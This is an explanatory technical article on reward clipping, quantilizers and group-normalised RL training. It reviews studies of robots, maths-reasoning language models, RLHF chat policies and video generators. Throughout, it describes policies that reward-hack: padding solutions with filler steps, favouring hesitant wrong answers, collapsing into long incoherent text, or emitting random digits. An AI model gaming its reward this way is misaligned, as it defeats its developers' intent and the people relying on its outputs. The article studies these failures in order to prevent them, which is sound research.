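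One proposed remedy is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility meets a target. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, objected that such an agent could often meet its target most easily by turning itself into a maximiser. A commenter gave the example of a game-show contestant whose target is 9 paperclips. A coin toss gives her either 8 paperclips or a choice between accepting 9 and holding out for 10. If she remains a satisficer, she will accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. Becoming a maximiser would make her hold out for 10 and raise her expected total to 9, so she becomes one to meet the target.

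Another commenter replied that the result depends on where the cap applies. If an agent caps the expected number of paperclips at 9, it will accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. If it caps the number in each outcome and then averages, it will prefer nine certain paperclips. Reward clipping works the second way, so it discourages gambling on tiny chances of huge rewards, but the agent still maximises the capped reward.

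Jessica Taylor's quantilizer doesn't maximise expected utility but picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary *New paper* (2015) explains. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if that action is sufficiently rare in the trusted distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, the expected hidden harm can therefore be at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. The same limit applies to clipping, because the clipped optimum under a vanishing KL penalty is a quantilizer with the reference model as its trusted distribution.

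Taylor's guarantee is the best available when the proxy can overstate performance by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. Carey proves that pure imitation or pure maximisation offers a better guarantee if the proxy can understate performance without limit. In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilizers always achieved more true reward than reinforcement learning on the proxy. They substantially outperformed pure imitation only in the hopping-robot task, and only at q = 0.01.

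*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where trusted distributions come from. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A likely reason is that the factor 1/q applies to each choice, so ten choices at q = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

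According to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, training a quantilizer is an open problem. Clipping with a small KL penalty has the right optimum, but the smaller the penalty, the more weakly it corrects any drift towards an exploit that scores above the cap.

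## Hard clipping: where it helps and how collapse gets past it

Engineers clipped rewards before anyone proposed clipping as a defence against exploitation. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to play dozens of Atari games and clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Some games award one point at a time and others award hundreds, so without clipping, a learning rate that suits one game could be far too large or too small for another.

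Clipping can also change which behavior earns the most reward. Suppose an agent has time to collect either two prizes of 10 points or one prize of 200. After clipping, the two small prizes are worth 2 in total and the large one is worth 1, so the agent learns to collect 20 points instead of 200. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues raised this objection in 2016 when they introduced PopArt, which leaves the rewards unclipped and continually rescales the values that the network learns to predict.

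### Capping a penalty so that the critic can learn

Rare, extreme rewards can still ruin a training run. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, used PPO to train controllers that bring simulated machines to a target position and hold them there. Their reward was r₀ − w · e, where r₀ depends only on position, e is a sum of squared speeds, and w is the weight of the speed penalty. In some runs they capped e at 4, so the penalty stopped growing beyond that point.

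They tested the cap on the Pendubot, a two-link pendulum with one motor, and on the Franka, a robot arm with seven joints. The figures below come from one random seed. The critic learns to predict the return, which is the total future reward.

| Machine | Speed penalty | Time held on target | Size of the lowest return | Critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | none | 6.87 s | 910 | 320 |
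| Pendubot | uncapped, w = 1 | 0.018 s | 3,010,000 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | capped, w = 1 | 5.72 s | 1,150 | 1,040 |
| Franka | none | 14.58 s | 69 | 0.5 |
| Franka | uncapped, w = 1 | 0.008 s | 1,910 | 1,090 |
| Franka | capped, w = 1 | 9.46 s | 187 | 149 |

Averages over five seeds showed the same pattern. With a heavy uncapped penalty the controllers failed, and the cap restored much of their performance.

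Zhang, Wang and Gao trace the failure to the critic, which learns by minimising squared error. An error of 1,000 on one return therefore adds as much to its loss as errors of 1 on a million returns. A few wild swings of the pendulum can dominate what the critic learns, and its errors carry over into the advantages used to update the policy. With the cap, the Pendubot's reward at each moment lies between −15 and 1. The critic trained on the capped reward assigned its highest values to positions around the upright target, whereas the critic trained on the uncapped reward learned a fragmented pattern with extreme values.

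This cap limits a penalty, so it puts a lower bound on the reward instead of an upper bound, and there was no exploitation for it to stop. The capped penalty was the second-best option, because both machines did better with no speed penalty. The position term already gives the controller a reason to brake, since a machine that arrives too fast overshoots the target and loses reward. This probably explains why the flat part of the capped penalty did no harm. When e is above 4, the penalty gives no incentive to slow down slightly, but the position term still does.

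### Paying for steps that do no work

Clipping has also stopped a real exploit. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. A program checked the final answer and gave a success reward if it was correct. Because that reward arrives only at the end of a solution, they added a process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step between 0 and 1 for correctness, and rewarded the policy for every step.

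The policy learned to write more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote five sensible-looking steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, then continued with steps of a single word or an emoji. The last few scored only between 0.12 and 0.20, but each one added to the total, which reached 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so the solution had more than 140 steps. After one pass through the training data, the model solved 11.16% of the test problems, down from 24.90% before training.

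The way Gao and colleagues labelled steps for the reward model may have contributed to this, although they do not make the connection. A larger model continued each partial solution eight times, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A step that reads "Step done" rarely spoils a solution, so this rule would usually mark it as correct.

An ordinary cap on each step's score would not remove the incentive. If every step earned at most 0.5, a solution with 300 steps could still earn 150. The remedy that Gao and colleagues call Clip therefore also subtracts the threshold η. If rₖ is the score of step k, the step earns

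min(rₖ − η, 0).

A good step now gets no reward, and a poor one gets a negative reward. Suppose, for illustration, that η is 0.9. The five opening steps above originally received a total of 4.78, and ten filler steps scoring 0.12 each would have added 1.2. Under Clip, the opening steps total 0 and the filler steps total −7.8.

Subtracting a constant from the reward usually doesn't change what a policy learns, because every answer loses the same amount. It matters here because the policy decides how many steps to write, and therefore how many times the constant is subtracted. Clip still doesn't penalize a needless step that scores above η, so the process reward gives the policy no reason to leave it out.

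Their other remedy, Delta, pays for the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. In a solution with K steps, the rewards are

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for each step before the last two,
- rₖ for the last step but one, and
- 0 for the last step, which the success reward already covers.

Adding up these rewards cancels every score except the first. For example, if the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0, which total 0.9. Inserting a hundred needless steps after the first would leave the total at 0.9.

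Delta may still leave a small incentive to pad. Gao and colleagues prove that, for any step except the last, the rewards from that step onwards add up to its own score plus the success reward. From the last step onwards, only the success reward remains. PPO's update for a step depends on the rewards from that step onwards, so writing one more harmless step before the answer appears slightly better than answering at once. The solution's total reward does not increase, because the extra step's score is deducted from the previous step's reward, but the update for the extra step doesn't include that deduction. Gao and colleagues do not discuss this effect. Applying Clip first would remove it, since a harmless step then scores at most 0.

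They trained for five passes through the data and tested on the MATH benchmark. A model can answer greedily, always choosing the most likely next token, or it can sample each token according to its probability.

| Training reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success + process, after 1 pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
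| Success + normalised process, after 2 passes | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Success + normalised process, after 5 passes | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Success + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Success + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Normalising the process rewards only delayed the collapse, whereas Clip and Delta each prevented it, but neither improved accuracy much over the success reward alone. Greedy accuracy was 0.28 percentage points lower with Clip alone than with the success reward, and 0.10 points higher with Delta alone. Both differences are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.65 points for an accuracy near 30% on 5,000 test problems, so both are compatible with no effect. The gains in sampled accuracy were larger. In five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding Clip and Delta together changed greedy accuracy by −0.42 to +0.68 points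 relative to the success reward alone, and raised sampled accuracy by 0.41 to 1.84 points.

Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions by hand and compared the returns under different rewards. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, or dividing the process reward by the number of steps, could still give a padded solution a higher return than the original. Under Clip, the return fell further as the padding grew.

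### Keeping wrong answers below right ones

In *ConfClip* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the exploit came from group normalisation. The researchers wanted to reward confident correct answers more than lucky guesses and penalise confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. They gave a correct answer a reward of s and a wrong one −s, where s is the model's confidence, measured as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer.

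Every correct answer still earns more than every wrong one, but GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. On a hard problem where most answers are wrong, that average is negative, and a hesitant wrong answer can score above it. The table shows an invented group of seven answers.

| Answers | Reward | Advantage | Clipped reward | Advantage after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, confidence 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.84 | 0.8 | +2.44 |
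| 3 wrong, confidence 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.02 | −0.9 | −0.49 |
| 3 wrong, confidence 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.41 | −0.8 | −0.32 |

Without the clip, the update makes three wrong answers more likely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues observe that when correct answers are scarce, the combined advantage of the wrong ones can exceed that of the correct ones, so the policy learns to give wrong answers with low confidence. Their clip keeps the rewards of correct answers between 0.8 and 1 and those of wrong answers between −1 and −0.8. The rewards of a correct and a wrong answer then differ by at least 1.6, while those of two wrong answers differ by at most 0.2.

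To test whether the clip was necessary, they removed it from a run with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. After a few steps the model produced only wrong answers. The probabilities it gave its own answers ended up several orders of magnitude lower than in the run with the clip, as the explanation predicts.

With the clip, confidence weighting gave modest gains over plain GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 63.07% to 64.34% on MATH and from 78.39% to 79.23% on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 71.49% to 72.36% on MATH and from 82.26% to 85.22% on GSM8K, but fell from 50.34% to 50.17% on a general knowledge test.

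Clipping does not prevent exploitation in a group where every answer is wrong. If three wrong answers have a confidence of 0.9 and four have a confidence of 0.2, clipping shrinks the gap between their rewards from 0.7 to 0.1, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels this reduction. With or without the clip, the advantages are −1.15 for the high-confidence answers and +0.87 for the low-confidence ones, so the update still favours low-confidence wrong answers.

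All three studies clipped a secondary part of the reward and left a reliable part to guide the policy. For the robots, the reliable part was the position term, and for the mathematics it was a program's check. For a chat assistant that answers open questions, the learned score is usually the whole reward, apart from the KL penalty. Clipping then has to stop exploitation on its own, and it can fail in several ways.

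### A reliable exploit against an uneven honest strategy

A cap penalises variation in scores, so it favours the strategy that reaches it most reliably. Suppose the cap c is 2 and an honest strategy's scores average 2, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Its average reward under the cap is 2 − 1/√(2π), or 1.60. An exploit whose scores average 10, with the same noise, practically always reaches the cap, so its average reward is 2.00. Clipping cuts the exploit's lead from 8 points to 0.40, but the exploit still earns more on average.

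How much the remaining lead matters depends on the source of the noise. If the honest answers differ in quality, half of them already reach the cap, and the policy can learn to give those. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the odds of the exploit over honest answers are then at most double their value in the reference model, however weak the penalty. If the policy has no control over the noise, for example because the scorer is erratic or luck affects the outcome, a lead of 0.40 multiplies the odds by 54 when the penalty's weight β is 0.1, and by more than 10³⁴ when β is 0.005.

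The lead shrinks as the honest strategy's average score rises above the cap. At an average score of 3 the honest strategy earns 1.92, and at 4 it earns 1.99. A low cap therefore reduces this problem, but it also gives more of the honest answers the same reward.

### Nothing to bring the policy back

When nearly all of a policy's answers score above the cap c because they are good, the policy just stops improving. But if it reached those scores by exploiting the reward model, the clipped score gives it no incentive to stop exploiting it.

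Only the KL penalty still pulls the policy back toward the reference model, and it can be weak. Fu and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.005 in their comparison of clipping with other treatments, discussed below. At that weight, if an exploit becomes a thousand times more likely than under the reference model, the penalty reduces its reward by 0.005 × ln 1000, or about 0.035 points. With a weight of 0.1, the reduction would be 0.69.

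The policy may still change on the flat part of the reward, because the critic's predictions are never exact and their errors produce nonzero advantages. Fu and colleagues' version of PPO also normalises the advantages, which usually means rescaling each batch to a fixed spread. When clipping removes the differences between rewards, this rescaling would magnify the critic's errors. The policy could then drift from good answers towards bad ones that also score above c. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and Fu and colleagues do not test it.

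### Exploits that score below the cap

Clipping affects only scores above the threshold, and some exploits stay below it. The filler steps that Gao and colleagues found scored less than 1 each, but there were enough of them to produce the return of 146. In *ConfClip*, the exploit earned a small negative reward, below that of any correct answer. A single cap for all answers would have had to be −0.8 to limit the exploit, and correct answers would then have earned no more than low-confidence wrong ones. The clip worked because a program could identify the wrong answers, so the researchers could cap them separately.

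A fault in a learned reward model can be just as moderate. Suppose a policy gives an ordinary answer 89% of the time, a padded one 10% and a good one 1%, and these score 0, 1.5 and 2. With a cap at 2 and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the padded answer 32% of the time and the good answer only 5%. Removing the cap would make no difference, because nothing scores above 2. Lowering the cap to 1.5 would give the padded and good answers the same reward, so the padded answer would be ten times as likely as the good one, as it was in the original policy.

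A cap is therefore most useful against exploits that score higher than good answers. If an exploit earns a moderate score but is much easier to find than a good answer, the designer has to repair the scorer or add another signal.

### A cap that rises with the policy

A designer who doesn't know what scores to expect may choose a moving threshold, such as clipping each score to within one standard deviation of the running mean. This adapts to any reward model, but as an exploit spreads, it can raise the cap meant to limit it.

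In an invented example, ordinary answers score 0, an exploit scores 10, and the running statistics reflect the policy's current mix of answers.

| Share of answers that use the exploit | Lower limit | Upper limit | Exploit's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10% | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 6 | 12 | 4 |

While the exploit is rare, the clip removes most of its lead over ordinary answers. As the exploit spreads, it raises both the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards, and by the time half of the answers use it, the clip has no effect. At 90%, the lower limit reduces the lead again by raising the rewards of ordinary answers, but the exploit still gets a higher reward.

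A moving cap also fails when scores rise gradually. As derived earlier, the incentive to push scores higher equals the share of answers whose scores are not clipped. With normally distributed scores of standard deviation 1 and a fixed cap at 5, that share falls from 84% when the policy's mean score is 4 to 50% at 5 and 2% at 7. If the limits instead move with the current mean, one standard deviation either side of it, the share stays at 68% however high the mean rises. If the running mean covers the whole history of training, the cap lags behind the policy but keeps rising as long as the policy's scores stay above that mean.

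### Eight treatments for one collapsing run

Fu and colleagues' main experiment included this kind of clip. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback-Binarized, a set of about 33,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model built on the same base picked the better answer in about 70% of test pairs. They then trained the policy with PPO for one pass through the prompts, once with the unchanged score and once with each of eight treatments of it.

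Three of the treatments alter the reward model. WARM averages the weights of five reward models, ODIN learns separate scores for quality and length, and Reg discourages extreme scores during training. The other five transform the reward model's output. Meanstd subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation, Clip is the moving clip described above, and Minmax rescales the score using the lowest and highest scores so far. LSC takes the logarithm of a sigmoid, and PAR, the paper's own method, uses a sigmoid.

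Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the final policies on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it compared their answers with the starting model's, and the win rates below are corrected for answer length. On MT-Bench, it scored two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Treatment | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | Answer length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.000% | 4.563 | 1.0 |
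| Unchanged score | 0.100% | 1.925 | 2.2 |
| WARM | 60.670% | 4.731 | 1.2 |
| ODIN | 0.000% | 1.356 | 4.1 |
| Reg | 0.000% | 1.450 | 2.1 |
| Meanstd | 0.030% | 1.506 | 3.5 |
| Clip | 0.000% | 1.256 | 3.4 |
| Minmax | 66.980% | 4.881 | 1.3 |
| LSC | 47.560% | 4.819 | 1.7 |
| PAR | 70.810% | 5.063 | 1.3 |

The clipped policy never beat the starting model and had the lowest MT-Bench score of all. The policy trained on the unchanged reward scored higher, but both had collapsed so completely that the difference means little. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the policy trained on the unchanged reward was asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and responded with a stream of phrases about cosmic threads and celestial gardens.

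The policies had improved before they collapsed. Fu and colleagues also tested the checkpoint from each run that had the highest win rate during training. For Clip, that checkpoint had a length-controlled win rate of 70.55% and scored 4.92 on MT-Bench. Without clipping, the figures were 70.48% and 4.94, so clipping made almost no difference to the best checkpoint. Anyone able to measure true reward during training could have stopped either run before it collapsed.

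In the training curves, the unchanged score, Meanstd, Clip and LSC all began to show exploitation when the proxy reward reached about 6. The proxy reward never rose that far with Minmax and PAR. A cap that stayed below 6 should have held the clipped policy back too, so Clip most likely failed because its threshold had risen along with the scores. Fu and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and they did not test it directly by running the same clip with fixed limits.

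Minmax also relies on running statistics, yet it did not collapse in the first pass, probably because it treats gaps between scores differently. Clip leaves gaps inside its limits at full size. Minmax divides every gap by the range of all scores seen so far, which never shrinks, and this makes the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty. If the range were 15 points, for example, a penalty of 0.005 would weigh as much as one of 0.075 on the original scale. Minmax may therefore have worked mainly as a stronger KL penalty. The protection was temporary, because both Minmax and WARM deteriorated when Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass.

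The order of operations may have weakened the clip further. Fu and colleagues deduct 0.01 points for every token beyond 300, and their code does this before it clips the score. An answer whose score is 4 points above the cap can therefore run 400 tokens over the limit before it loses any reward. If the deduction came after the clip, every extra token would reduce the reward. Deducting first could have contributed to the length of the clipped policy's answers, but it cannot be the main cause, because answers grew just as long under Meanstd, which has no cap.

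### Ceilings that stay where they are

The same researchers also tried fixed ceilings. One, min(r, 5.0), was below the reward of about 6 at which exploitation had begun. Over two passes through the data, lowering the ceiling reduced exploitation. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, with a lower proxy reward and a higher win rate. Fu and colleagues report these runs as training curves, without benchmark scores, so there is no direct numerical comparison with the eight treatments.

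These results support the idea that a clip fails when its threshold moves, but the moving clip also differs from the fixed one in having a floor as well as a ceiling. With a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, for instance, answers that score 3 and 5 both receive a reward of 5, so the clip erases differences between poor answers that a fixed ceiling would preserve. The same answer's reward also changes during training, so the critic has to keep relearning its value. When the mean was 0, the answer that scores 3 would have received a reward of 1.

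The fixed ceiling worked on a reward model whose failure point the researchers could see in their curves by comparing the proxy reward with the win rate according to a stronger judge. The value 6 is meaningless for a reward model with a different scale.

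## Stalled training: ties, flat regions and group normalisation

A fixed cap on the reward limits exploitation, but training stalls once every answer reaches the cap. Until then, how strongly the rewards change the policy depends on how the algorithm processes them after capping. GRPO's group normalisation can undo much of the intended effect of a cap or saturating function.

### How normalisation magnifies small differences

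Suppose the cap c is 2 and GRPO compares a group of four answers. If all four score 2 or more, they all receive a reward of 2 and an advantage of zero.

Now suppose that one of the four answers scores 1.99. The mean is 1.9975 and the standard deviation, by which GRPO divides, is about 0.0043, so the three capped answers each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. If the fourth answer had scored 0, the standard deviation would have been 0.87, but the advantages would have been the same. In general, if one answer in a group of G falls short of the others by d, and the others are tied, the standard deviation is d√(G − 1)/G. Dividing by it cancels d, so however small the shortfall, each tied answer gets an advantage of 1/√(G − 1) and the other answer gets −√(G − 1).

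Updates from a clipped reward normally shrink as more answers reach the cap, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes each group produce either no update, when all its rewards are tied, or a full-strength one. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of reaching the cap, 43% of groups of eight are tied there. At 99%, the figure is 92%. In the remaining groups, an answer that narrowly misses the cap can count as heavily as a complete failure.

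The next table applies each transformation to an invented group with scores of 3, 5, 8 and 12.

| Reward | Rewards | Advantages after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3, 5, 8, 12 | −1.18, −0.59, +0.29, +1.47 |
| Sigmoid | 0.953, 0.993, 0.9997, 0.99999 | −1.72, +0.35, +0.67, +0.69 |
| Clipped at 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Reflected at 2 | 1, −1, −4, −8 | +1.18, +0.59, −0.29, −1.47 |

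The sigmoid squeezes the four rewards into a range of less than 0.05, but normalisation stretches them out again and restores the full push towards higher scores. Some of the protection survives, because the answers that scored 8 and 12 still have almost the same advantage. But the push no longer weakens as scores rise. Scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6 give advantages of −1.64, +0.04, +0.68 and +0.92, and scores of 10, 11, 12 and 13 give −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91, even though the gaps between their rewards are about a thousand times smaller.

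Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the push eventually weakens again as scores rise. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages for the scores from 10 to 13 shrink to between −0.24 and +0.13, while those for the scores from 3 to 6 hardly change. The score at which the push fades therefore depends on the size of the constant.

Reflection reverses the order of scores above the threshold c, and normalisation preserves the reversal. If every score in a group is above c, the advantages are exactly the negatives of those the original scores would give, so training pushes the policy back towards lower scores equally strongly whether it has overshot by 10 points or by 0.01.

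### Keeping the size of the differences

One remedy is to divide by a number that doesn't depend on the group. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method called Target-Aware GRPO. The method passes each score through a smooth function that levels off around a target T, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by a scale measured at the start of each stage of training and kept fixed until the next.

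For small differences within a group, the advantage is then proportional to the difference in scores multiplied by the slope of the function, which is

1 / (1 + e^((m − T)/η)),

where m is the group's mean score and η sets the width of the bend. With η = 1, the slope is 0.95 when the group's mean is 3 points below the target, 0.5 at the target and 0.05 when it is 3 points above. The updates therefore weaken as the scores pass the target, as the designer intended. In the earlier example, a fixed scale of 1 would give the answer that scored 1.99 an advantage of −0.0075 and the answer that scored 0 an advantage of −1.5.

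Weng and colleagues also move the target in stages, from a level typical of the generator's own attempts at the desired style to the 75th percentile of real examples' scores. They reweight the steps by which the model turns noise into video so that no step dominates the update.

A video generator with 1.3 billion parameters was trained to produce Japanese-style animation. A separate classifier, which was not part of the reward, measured style strength as a percentile. VBench and VideoScore2 are automatic tests of video quality.

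| Measure | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Target-Aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style strength, mean | 61.7 | 67.2 | 71.7 |
| Style strength, weakest fifth of videos (upper limit) | 45.7 | 51.0 | 60.4 |
| VBench: consistency of subject | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.970 |
| VBench: amount of motion | 0.120 | 0.145 | 0.280 |
| VBench: aesthetic quality | 0.656 | 0.646 | 0.636 |
| VideoScore2, mean | 3.877 | 3.948 | 3.936 |
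| Added style when the prompt did not ask for it | 0 | 0.143 | 0.063 |

The average of the three VBench measures rose from 0.589 with ordinary GRPO to 0.629 with the new method, but only motion improved, while consistency and aesthetic quality fell slightly. Apart from the stronger style, the clearest benefit was that the style appeared less in videos that should not have had it.

These results do not show how much the fixed scale contributed, because the comparison with ordinary GRPO, which used the unbounded score, also changes the reward function, the moving target and the step weights. Weng and colleagues do not report the most informative run, which would have combined the bounded reward with the usual group standard deviation. They also do not report how much the results vary between random seeds. A fixed scale weakens the training signal near the target, so it does not obviously explain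 the stronger style. The moving target or the step weights may account for that part of the gain.

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes a less drastic change, subtracting each group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In a batch of two groups with rewards of 2, 2, 2, 1.99 and 2, 2, 2, 0, the low answer in the first group gets an advantage of −0.012, and the one in the second gets −2.45. This preserves the difference between a near miss and a failure as long as some groups in the batch still vary widely. If the rewards saturate on every prompt, the batch's standard deviation shrinks too, and dividing by it magnifies small differences again.

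Liu and colleagues tested the change on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that they were training to give shorter answers. With ordinary GRPO, its accuracy on a set of competition problems kept falling. With batch normalisation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% higher at a similar answer length.

### Discarding tied groups

The same experiments show how common complete ties can be. With a binary reward, the policy can get stuck at either the lowest or the highest reward. Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to correct answers of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 to all others. At the start of training, all 16 answers earned 0 on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 earned 1 on nearly 40% of the prompts.

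To fix this, they discarded tied groups and sampled new prompts until the batch was full. Answers then shortened at first and grew again to use the available length, whereas without this step they settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. The complete recipe, which also raised the upper limit on PPO-style probability ratios, cut answer length by more than 70% and recovered all the lost accuracy.

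Discarding ties may help because it fills each update with prompts that still provide information. Liu and colleagues instead say that easy prompts had dominated the batch and taught the model to be too brief, but a tied group has zero advantages, so the model cannot learn brevity directly from it.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that discarding tied groups and resampling leaves the reward gradient per generated answer unchanged on average. Resampling only concentrates the same gradient into fewer steps. If one answer in a thousand differs from the rest, a program has to generate about 125 groups of eight to find one that is not tied. A KL penalty acts once per step, so resampling makes it act about 125 times less often per generated answer.

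Resampling has another drawback when the reward is capped, which neither paper discusses. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model on some prompt, all its answers to that prompt may score above the cap. Resampling then discards the prompt every time, so training never corrects the exploit.

### Every answer equally bad

A tie doesn't have to occur at a high reward. In the blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was

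−|20 − length in characters|,

so a summary of exactly the right length earned 0 and anything longer or shorter earned less. The model generated eight answers to each prompt, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer, and the weight of the KL penalty was 0.001.

Before training had covered 1% of the data, the model was filling all 256 tokens with random numbers. The post also gives the length of these answers as 256 characters, which would make every reward −236. All eight answers received the same reward, so their advantages were zero and learning stopped.

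The model probably chose numbers because digits take up fewer characters per token than prose, although Mukherjee does not give this explanation. At about four characters per token, 256 tokens of ordinary prose would be about 1,000 characters long and earn a reward near −1,000. A model that keeps running into the token limit can therefore improve its reward by writing digits. Stopping after a few words would have earned a much higher reward, but once none of the sampled answers did so, GRPO had no short answer to reinforce.

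With the advantages at zero, only the KL penalty still affected the policy. The measured divergence from the original model, which had become high during the collapse, soon fell to about 0.05 and stayed there, but the reward remained flat. One possible reason is that the original model also tends to continue a long string of random numbers with more numbers. The two models can then agree closely on each next token, even though the original would hardly ever have started such an answer.

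The reward in this run had no cap, and the tie came from the limit on answer length. But a clip would produce the same tie if every answer in a group used an exploit and scored above c. The normalised advantages would then be zero, as they would be for a group of excellent answers. Of the fixes Mukherjee suggests, only a language model that penalises incoherent text would change what the reward measures. The others are a larger model, a better prompt, a shorter token limit and a stronger KL penalty.

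### Flat regions in the score

Training can also stall without group normalisation if the reward is flat over part of the range that the policy passes through. Che and colleagues study models that should decline questions they are likely to get wrong. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.75 for λ = 3.

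One recommendation is that the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and that the designer apply the threshold only afterwards. The reward for a reported confidence h is the Brier score, 1 − (Y − h)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score has slope 2(q − h) with respect to h, so training moves h towards q from either side.

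In a simulation, this score was constant for every reported confidence below the threshold of 0.750. The learned confidence stopped just below the threshold, at 0.7499. The change had looked harmless because the finished system will decline the question whether the confidence is 0.7 or 0.2.

This happens because the slope of the expected score is zero below the threshold of 0.75. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.2 and the initial confidence is 0.9. The slope is −1.4 at 0.9 and still −1.1 as the report approaches 0.75, but below that point the score no longer pushes the report towards 0.2. A penalty for departing from the initial model pushes the report back up, and the score pushes it down again as soon as it crosses 0.75. When Che and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the confidence settled above the threshold, and the model answered questions that it should have declined.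 At every penalty strength they tried, the finished system did no better with the flattened score than with the original one. An honest report still earns the highest expected score, but when the true chance is below the threshold, so does every other report below the threshold.

A stall can be worse when the model chooses during training whether to answer or decline. If a is the probability of answering, the gradients of both the reward and the KL penalty contain the factor a(1 − a). As a approaches zero, both gradients vanish, so the model stops learning from the reward when to answer, and the penalty stops moving it back towards the original model.

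Che and colleagues observed this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering, measured on 500 questions it could answer, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. By the end, the reward's gradient was zero and the penalty's was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a control run that ignored the rewards for hard questions, the model kept answering. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model stalled for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, so such stalls may be temporary.

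Those runs did not divide by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by it would add the distortion described above. When a model rarely answers, most groups contain no answers, and most of the others contain exactly one. With eight samples per group, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and a lone wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 4.5. Training then encourages answers that are right more than half the time, although with a penalty of 4.5 the model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right.

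### Ties made on purpose

Some differences between rewards should not affect training. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many reward models are oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good answers. When the prompt asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. GRPO would turn the gap between the two correct answers into a strong preference.

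The method estimates how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times, each time with a random 2% of its units switched off. It then groups answers into a cluster when their scores are probably close. For two of the reward models, this means at least an 80% chance that the scores are within 10 points of each other. Every answer in a cluster receives the cluster's rank as its reward.

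Under simplifying assumptions, Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the right thresholds can remove all the spurious differences without losing any real ones, provided that answers of different quality have clearly separated scores. On a benchmark with several equally good answers per question, however, clustering raised the share of equal pairs that one reward model treated as equal from 41.4% to 78.5% but reduced the share of unequal pairs that it ranked correctly from 97.0% to 82.6%.

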